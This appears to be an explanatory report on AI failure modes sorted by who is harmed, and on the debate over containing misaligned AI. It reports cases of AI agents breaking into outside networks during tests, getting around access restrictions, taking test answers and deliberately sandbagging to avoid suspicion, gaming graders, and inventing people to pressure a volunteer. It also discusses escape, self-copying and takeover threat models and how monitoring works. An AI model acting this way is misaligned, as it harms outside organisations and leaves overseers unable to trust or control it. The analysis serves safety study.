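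Selective reporting also makes it impossible to say what share of AI accidents harm only the developer. If OpenAI's agents had taken over its research cluster and left Hugging Face alone, OpenAI might never have disclosed it. Harm to outsiders is more likely to become public because the victims can complain, but two of Anthropic's three victims didn't know they had been harmed.

None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe. In the 2026 tests, the agents ran on computers that the developers or their testers controlled, so someone could always switch them off. At AISI, staff did so an hour after learning of the problem. At Anthropic, the runs had ended long before anyone noticed what had happened.

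## AI failure modes sorted by who would be harmed

The incidents so far cover only some of the ways an AI system can fail. A developer, meaning the company that trains the model, can lose a lot of money on a model that harms no one else, or give away a model that harms strangers. This section treats the developer as the actor and orders failures from those that mostly harm the developer to those the developer can no longer stop.

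### Failures that mainly hurt the developer

A developer can spend heavily on a model that turns out too unreliable to sell. In November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a model built to help scientists summarise research. Users soon showed that it invented convincing papers and facts, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Users who believe a false answer may suffer, so the harm to others depends on how many people try the model before the developer withdraws it. Rivals lose nothing and may gain customers, which helps the careful developers among them.

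When a training run fails, the loss usually falls only on the company training the model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks, and some of them break. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models, most of them from hardware faults. It lost little time because it regularly saved copies of the partly trained model and could resume from the latest one. Even if the whole run is wasted, nobody outside the company has used the model. But a model that can run code or use the internet during training can do damage long before anyone sells it.

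AI systems that help with research can produce false results. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system could make programs for graphics chips run 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users found that one of the programs ran more slowly, and Sakana admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the software that checked the results. The company suffered some embarrassment and had to redo the work. A false result about safety would be worse for everyone else, because a developer that wrongly believes a model is safe will release it. Repeating the test with separately written checking software would catch many such errors.

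Sabotage also hits the developer first. In 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for tampering with its model training and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the tampering hadn't affected its commercial products. A misaligned AI could interfere with far more of a company's work than one intern can. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic worries that a model could hide faults in that code, poison the training data of later models or skew safety research. The developer may not notice the sabotage, and the harm reaches other people when it releases a product built on the sabotaged work. Careful review helps, though a reviewer that is another copy of the same model might share its aims.

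An agent with permission to delete files could destroy its developer's data. The best protection is a backup that the agent can't reach. In 2017, a human engineer at GitLab, which stores software projects for other companies, deleted a live database by mistake. The usual backups didn't work, and GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy six hours earlier. Customers lost six hours of comments and other records. If the database had held only GitLab's own data, the loss wouldn't have affected anyone else.

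### Mixed cases

When a developer's secrets leak, its rivals may get valuable methods for free and gain ground on it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and stole details of its technology. The *New York Times* revealed this a year later and reported that OpenAI's executives had decided not to tell the public, partly because the hacker hadn't taken any customer data. A company willing to use stolen methods may not be especially careful itself, so leaks don't necessarily shift the advantage to more careful developers. Bystanders are in danger if the secrets make it easier to build a harmful model. Developers can limit the loss by giving no single employee or agent access to everything.

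If someone steals an AI model's weights, the main victims may be people whom the thief attacks or defrauds with the model. The developer still has its own copy and can go on selling access to it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. This makes stolen weights more dangerous than stolen plans for a model. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

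A developer can't take back stolen weights, so it has to stop a thief before the copying finishes, and slower copying gives it more time. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can move a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. By then the thief would have copied 225 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the total. If the developer capped the connection at one megabyte per second, copying everything would take more than 11 days. A cap doesn't protect a password, which an intruder can copy instantly.

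When an AI product gives dangerous advice or encourages someone in distress, its customers are harmed first. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user within hours. But a customer may already have acted on the advice, which may also harm other people, such as the patients of a doctor who trusted it.

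The prospect of losing customers doesn't always produce the right amount of care. In some economic models that Trout reviews, firms selling near-identical products compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is worthwhile, while firms whose customers have no close substitute take too little. Switching chatbots is easy for most individuals but much harder for a company that has built its software around one model.

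When many organizations depend on one AI model, it can fail for all of them at once. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's yearly revenue was about $3 billion, and its share price recovered within a year.

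A crash would be obvious, but if a model began making subtle mistakes in thousands of companies' accounts, the mistakes might go unnoticed for months. Some of those companies might not know that their suppliers used the model. Developers can reduce this danger by releasing updates to a few customers at a time, and customers can reduce it by keeping a backup that uses a different model.

### Failures that leave the developer's hands

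Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. This lets small companies use a powerful model cheaply and independent researchers study it, but the developer gives up control of it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 2 chat model for under $200. The following year Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta could not switch the model off.

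The victim of a misused open model could be anyone, and may never find out which model the attacker used. The developer often charges nothing for the weights, so it has no sales to lose if victims complain. The developer can do the most to prevent harm before publication, by testing what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Supporters of open release point out that if criminals can already get an equally capable model elsewhere, publishing one more adds little danger. This argument is weakest for a model that is well ahead of any other available model.

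A model might also copy itself to outside computers without permission. The owners of those computers would be the first victims. A traditional computer worm can run on almost any office machine, but a large AI model needs expensive chips, which slows its spread. If one copy needs a server that rents for $500 a day, a hundred copies would cost $50,000 a day, which the model would have to earn or steal. Cloud companies could stop it by checking their customers' identities and shutting down suspicious accounts. A smaller model would need less hardware and be harder to eliminate.

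A model could avoid those costs by running without permission on its developer's own chips. METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very robust. Developers have introduced more capable models since then.

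An AI can do damage elsewhere without copying itself, as the 2026 test incidents showed. Switching off an agent ends its part in an attack but doesn't recover stolen data or remove harmful programs it left behind. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, its Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The potential victims therefore include organisations with good security.

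Most unwanted actions on outside networks have been much less serious. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world effects.

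An AI takeover or a gradual loss of human influence would harm the developer along with everyone else.

| Failure | First victim | How it could harm others | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model too unreliable to sell | Developer | Early users rely on it | Testing and quick withdrawal |
| Failed training run | Developer | Hardly at all, unless the model can use tools | Saved copies of the model |
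| False research results | Developer | A false safety result leads to a release | Independent repetition |
| Internal sabotage | Developer | Faults pass into products and later models | Review and monitoring |
| Destruction of its own data | Developer | Some of the data belongs to customers | Backups beyond the agent's reach |
| Leaked secrets | Developer | Less careful groups build dangerous models | Limits on who can read what |
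| Stolen weights | Developer | Thieves run the model without safeguards | Tight security and capped connections |
| Harm to customers | Customers | Customers act on bad advice | Complaints, lawsuits and updates |
| One model failing everywhere | Customers | Services that many people need stop together | Gradual updates and alternative suppliers |
| Misuse of open weights | The misuser's target | Anyone can download, alter and share the model | Testing before publication |
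| Self-copying | Owners of the computers it uses | New copies appear faster than people remove them | Weight security and checks by cloud companies |
| Action on outside networks | Outside organisations | Stolen passwords open further systems | Isolation, monitoring and a quick shutdown |

### Conditions that keep the harm with the developer

A failure is most likely to harm only the developer if the model has few users and little access to the outside world, someone detects the problem quickly, the damage is reversible, and the developer controls every copy of the model.

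A fault that is fixed quickly can still expose people to a faulty model for more total hours than one that lasts for days, if the model has many more users. For simplicity, assume that everyone uses the model constantly. A fault that lasts ten days in a model with 100 users causes 24,000 hours of exposure, while a fault that lasts one hour in a model with 100 million users causes 100 million hours. The developer of the popular model would have to notice and fix the fault in less than a second to keep exposure down to 24,000 hours.

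An AI model with no users can still harm outsiders if it can reach their computers. No customer was using OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt the output of research runs within 35 seconds of an order.

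Those 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in by one of the company's models, which happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months, until August. Anthropic's first search had missed some of the test runs that had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

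Slow detection may be tolerable if the damage is reversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup a month later, but it can't undo the theft of a trade secret, even if it detects the theft within a minute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, partly because a developer may get several chances to catch a reversible threat but only one to catch an irreversible one.

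Developers have a commercial reason to relax all five of the conditions that protect everyone else. A model with few users earns little, and one without outside access can't do much of the work that customers pay for. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### Is it enough to keep a model inside the company?

Internal use seems to satisfy most of these conditions. A model that never leaves the company can't give customers bad advice, and a criminal can't sign up to use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies have discussed reserving future models for internal use. More than two dozen people familiar with these debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because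 the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these worries are among thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

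There is good evidence for Anthropic's reply, although it is a convenient one for a company that makes its money by selling access to models. Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers may also give internal models far more power than any customer gets. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an unreleased system, Model 2, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A flaw in a model used for those tasks could affect the products Anthropic releases.

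For kinds of misalignment it already knows about or expects only in particular situations, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest danger level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

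Outsiders also find it harder to check an internal model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

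METR reviewed that newer assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from Anthropic's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But reviewers who see only the developer's account can check its reasoning, not whether it has missed something. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect different terms for future reviews.

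Internal use therefore prevents misuse by customers and large-scale product failures, but leaves the risks of theft, sabotage and action on outside networks. If it lasted, the public, and perhaps the government, would also know less and less about the most capable systems. Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Those products would bring back some of the risks from customers, though customers would have less direct access to the model.

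### Will developers fix failures that cost them nothing?

A developer has an obvious reason to fix faults that drive customers away. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address criticism of their cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Critics of the industry argue that developers will deal with such complaints but neglect faults that are hidden or harm only people who aren't customers.

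A lapse at Anthropic fits this argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. A contractor who never asks about bioweapons cannot notice that the filter is missing. The blogger thezvi mentions another lapse in *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Anthropic eventually disclosed both problems itself.

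A fault can survive because the developer doesn't know about it or because it harms only other people. A developer would want to stop a model from sabotaging its research, but it can't fix sabotage it hasn't detected. Another developer may know that criminals use its open weights and lose nothing by leaving them online. Fines or lawsuits could change the second developer's behaviour, but they would do less for the first, which already wants to stop the sabotage.

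Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose tests reveal 100 kinds of bad behaviour in a model, and retraining removes 70 of them but teaches the model to avoid the other 30 only when it recognises a test. The tests now find nothing, so the developer can truthfully advertise a perfect score. A competitor that spends more to remove all 100 gets the same score.

### Models that learn to please their graders

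Some evidence now suggests that training can push models in this direction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developer wants or to work out what the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

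The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later.

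A more capable model might absorb the documents better, which would make it more responsive to everybody's preferences. Højmark and colleagues checked for this in separate coding tests that set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leaders. Those results changed comparatively little during training, while the preference for the grader tended to grow. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

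The results don't show how often products on sale break promises, because developers add safety training before release and these tests mostly involved coding. But grader-pleasing also appears in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos got a test's answers without permission and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect one would look suspicious. In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled cases, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

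A model that does whatever it predicts its graders will reward may sell very well, but it causes trouble when nobody is grading it or when the grader is wrong. Ordinary safety tests may miss the problem because the model also does what it predicts the tests will reward. Retraining can fail to fix it too, if the model learns only that a certain answer is penalized in a certain setting.

Customer feedback can favour a fault when it is used to train and test a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. Its training had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users in trials seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. People then shared absurd examples online, and the public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days.

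### The same safety work may reduce both kinds of failure

An optimist can reply that one fix can address several faults. A stronger barrier around an agent, for example, protects the developer as well as strangers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also compromised its own research systems, so even a company that cared only about its own computers would have had good reason to contain the agents.

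Cheating on tests is another fault that customers care about. Programmers complained in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models that May, it reported that they were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that especially invited them. Training models not to cheat might have the wider benefit of making them less sensitive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues found that training that encouraged cheating had the opposite effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Changing the model's beliefs about what the grader would reward shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before that training and 86 points afterwards.

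The experiment didn't test that reverse effect, and a model could also learn to cheat only where it won't get caught. Detecting this requires tests the model can't recognise, or tools that read its internal activity. Developers get some benefit from such tools, but Trout's review suggests they will invest too little in them. Firms must pay for the research before they make any sales, tougher competition leaves each firm with fewer sales to recover its costs, and rivals can benefit from research they didn't pay for.

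People inside the companies disagree about how much commercial pressure distorts safety work. Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, even though researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack even though the attack hadn't harmed OpenAI's customers, which is evidence against the most cynical version of the argument. The pause lasted two weeks for the models the company was preparing to release, and OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research. In September it also initially limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, which presumably cost it some sales. But by the time of the pause, the attack was public and the company was facing close scrutiny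 ahead of its share sale.

Publicity can substitute for customer complaints only after somebody has noticed the harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a model is safe before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not anyone has complained. Developers would then have to look for hidden faults to keep training, though they would still collect most of the evidence themselves.

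## The dispute over whether misaligned AI could be confined to its developer

In the AI incidents of 2026, people could still switch the agents off. Researchers disagree about what would happen if they couldn't. Some expect ordinary safeguards to limit the damage from a misaligned AI, as they do for most dangerous products. Others think a capable enough system would move against its developer first and then against others. As before, "the reckless actor" means the developer, except where an argument concerns the companies or countries that use the technology.

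### Why dangerous products rarely ruin the world

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that if an unsafe technology's failures harm mainly the people who use it, they will give it up once the danger outweighs the benefit. If the benefit is larger, they will accept the danger and come out ahead on average, although some will end up worse off.

Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 a year to its owner and has a 1% chance each year of causing the owner $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $500, so the owner gains $500 a year on average. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $1,500, and nobody who knows the odds would buy the machine. Either way, the machine doesn't make the world worse off on average.

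An unsafe technology can therefore do great damage only if its failures fall mainly on people who don't use it. Suppose a machine brings its owner a net gain of $500 a year but does $5,000 of damage to the neighbours. The owner still benefits from running it, although everyone together loses $4,500.

Even then, Garfinkel expects the damage to shrink, because people have less reason to use a technology the more dangerous it is, and everyone has some reason to make it safer. The damage lasts only if a failure leaves nobody able to fix the technology, for instance because everyone is dead. Garfinkel therefore worries more about technologies that harm outsiders even when they work perfectly.

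Another researcher objected that competition can make people accept terrible risks. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air to be ready for war, even though some were likely to crash. One crashed in Greenland in 1968 without causing a nuclear explosion. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which had officially banned nuclear weapons from its territory but could not enforce the ban or offer the Americans a safer substitute.

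Garfinkel agreed that this can happen but thought it needed an unusual combination of conditions. The technology must greatly benefit its users, put them in little danger, endanger many other people, and become safer only slowly. Nuclear weapons fit these conditions well. A country that fears invasion will run large risks to have them, they exist to kill other people, and keeping them ready to launch makes a mistaken launch more likely. Garfinkel found it easiest to imagine AI accidents doing permanent harm if the AI resembled such a weapon, and much harder if the accidents came from many ordinary uses.

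This argument depends on users knowing roughly how dangerous the technology is. A developer that underestimates the danger may use it even when the risks far outweigh the benefits. Garfinkel also grants that people can't correct a failure that kills everyone, so the argument can't establish whether misaligned AI could cause one.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They argued that companies would have good reason to be careful, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They also argued that regulators should step in where companies could leave others to bear the losses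 from accidents, as steamboat and mining companies once did.

Narayanan and Kapoor applied similar reasoning to countries. If a country lets its businesses adopt AI carelessly, most of the accidents will happen there, so it gains little by lowering its standards to match a rival's. They compared this with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, because people felt the effects of plant accidents locally and turned against nuclear power.

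The comparison shows which country suffers from an accident, but not which company does. The gas at Bhopal stayed in one region of India, yet Union Carbide bore very little of the loss. Chernobyl doesn't fit even for countries, because its fallout crossed borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, where the more careful company, Waymo, did best, although its rich owner probably helped.

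They name three exceptions to their optimism. A company might be so large that its failure harms everyone before the market can punish it, for example if one AI agent controlled nearly every consumer device and destroyed people's data. Military AI raises different problems, which they leave aside. An agent might also escape from even an obscure company and copy itself. The dispute is mostly about this last exception, so the argument that accidents are local does little to resolve it.

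Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give an AI important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might behave well only until it has more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem that developers can tackle with tests, monitoring and other AI systems.

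They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Until the answer is known, a speculative risk can justify precautions as well as research.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

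The attack on Hugging Face challenged this view because it happened during a test, while the original essay had argued that most of AI's dangers would come from its widespread use. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

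They still think investing in control would do more good than investing in alignment. Control means limiting what an AI can do, whatever its aims, while alignment means giving it the aims its developer intended. They favour making companies liable for what their agents do and building defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will require better ones.

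Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation they are founding. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, though they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of that transformation. They call for serious institutional reform and regard resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, as the most neglected defence. Their position depends less on confining an accident to the company that caused it, because a resilient society could survive damage that spreads.

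### Why many different aims lead to the same conflict

Resilience may not help against a system that works to overcome it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that AIs with very different aims would have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Suppose a company tells an AI to maximise the number of parcels a warehouse ships over ten years. If someone switches it off after one year, it ships nothing for the other nine. More computers would help it plan, and more money would buy more robots.

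The same reasoning applies if the aim is to prove theorems or raise a test score. Almost any long-term aim gives a system some reason to gather resources, avoid being shut down, and stop people from changing its aim, even if the system doesn't fear death or hate people. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

The argument is weaker for systems with limited aims. An AI that only has to finish a report by Friday has little use for another data centre. Nobody has shown that ordinary training reliably produces long-term aims, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents that relentlessly pursue one badly chosen score to be more useless than dangerous. But companies want agents that can manage long projects, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had only the limited aim of doing well on a test.

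A system that escaped its developer's control would have reasons to keep gathering resources. A government could seize its computers, a cloud company could cut it off, and another developer could build a rival AI with different aims. Other people would also still own nearly all the world's chips, factories and power stations. Tan contrasts this with Chernobyl, arguing that the damage from an ordinary industrial accident is limited, while the damage from an AI that keeps gathering resources could be global and might have no limit.

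Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody knows exactly what aims a system has acquired. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would probably have aims incompatible with human survival, and it would win any conflict. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer's computers before anyone there notices a problem.

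Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that developers could learn from their mistakes, which is how Garfinkel expects technologies to become safer. They argue that developers can practise on weak systems, but the first system able to defeat humanity must already be safe. The book compares this to launching a space probe that engineers can't reach to repair.

The conclusion that containment will fail is much more certain than the argument for it justifies. Containment would fail against a system clever enough to defeat any defence, but this doesn't show how soon such a system will exist, or how a system only somewhat better than people would fare against billions of them with AI of their own.

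### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is less certain but expects the danger soon. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He described the risk over three years as "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

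In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year at the current pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the risk for the year can't be higher than that chance.

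Christiano worries first about training that rewards high scores rather than real help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano's example was the agent in the British government's test that invented people to pressure a software volunteer. Better grading may help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

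Even a developer that noticed the danger might be unable to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano considers the leading companies' security too weak to stop theft. If one of them slowed down to make its system safe, a thief could get ahead by using a stolen copy. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to twelve months.

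Christiano spoke as a private citizen, not for OpenAI, and admitted that few people share this view about algorithms. But the point about theft doesn't depend on the 10% figure, because even a small chance of takeover is harder for one developer to manage if others can copy its system.

### Losing influence without a takeover

A developer's ability to switch off its AI would not prevent every way people could lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI escaped or planned to seize power.

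Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. A government that gets half its tax revenue from wages has to take a general strike seriously, but it could ignore one if AI companies provided 95% of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, there will be less pressure on each to serve human interests.

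No single developer causes AI to replace human workers. A company that keeps its human staff when AI is cheaper loses customers to companies that don't, and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. As with climate change, everyone can see the problem coming and still have a reason to contribute to it. This can happen even if all the systems do exactly what their buyers ask.

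This resembles the kind of harm that worried Garfinkel more, which comes from technology that works properly. Narayanan and Kapoor also take gradual damage seriously, including inequality, job losses and the decline of democracy. They think such harms are unlikely to be existential, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently.

People who own shares in AI companies would still have income, and voters could tax those companies or keep certain jobs for humans. A slow loss of influence also leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough time, because the companies and governments that would have to act would themselves be growing less dependent on people. It is very hard to predict how quickly governments would stop responding to voters.

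### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement about AI takeover concerns how far one system could get ahead of everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people working with AI can match AI alone in most important tasks, even though they can't in chess. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an escaped system would face many more opponents, each roughly as capable as it is.

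The size of a developer's lead in capability depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next, and capability can be measured on a single scale. If capability doubles every year, the leading system is 19% more capable than its rival. If using AI to do AI research makes capability double every month, the leading system is eight times as capable.

Constantin reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results, such as many mathematical proofs, and open-ended work. They asked frontier agents to do AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But they tested only those agents, and Christiano's warning is about their successors.

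Defenders may be able to contain an AI that is better than theirs. They can inspect its internal activity, restrict its access and run many monitors at once. Hugging Face's staff stopped OpenAI's agents with help from another company's model. However, defenders have to protect hospitals, power grids and millions of badly maintained computers, while an attacker needs to breach only a few of them. Kapoor and Narayanan now consider it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity.

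A developer's response to an escape attempt may matter as much as its ability to detect one. Suppose monitoring catches 99% of an AI's escape attempts, each independently of the others. If the developer permanently shuts the system down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance of an escape is 1%. If it blocks the attempts it catches but keeps the system running, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Commercial pressure to keep the system running could therefore undo much of the benefit of good monitoring.

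Smaller failures could warn people to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan say such warnings have already come, because misbehaving agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a more capable system might hide its aims until resistance was hopeless. The 2026 incidents show that some warnings come early, but they don't rule out a later system that gives no warning.

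A warning also has to change what developers do. Tan expects disasters short of extinction to have little effect on a winner-take-all race, because the prize is still there afterwards. OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face is at least some evidence against this.

People also have to trace a harm to its cause before they can learn from it. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, this is much easier for car crashes than for social media. Developers took up to seven months to discover the 2026 break-ins, which was tolerable only because the agents did little damage. If a system were copying itself, even a week could be too long. The gradual loss of human influence seems more like the harm from social media, since nobody could identify the day or the product that caused it.

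### What forecasts and surveys can add

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites figures from 0% to almost 100% and calls them guesstimates. The table compares a few estimates, using the median for each group.

| Who | Possible outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
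| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years at full speed | About 50% |

The two answers from the 2023 survey are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than from AI overall. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, but hundreds answered each one, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The wording probably affected their answers.

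Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median estimate of about 50% among people who chose to attend a talk on AI at Harvard, ten times the figure for the AI researchers. Slight differences in the questions and advances in AI between the surveys may partly explain the gap, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to attend such a talk.

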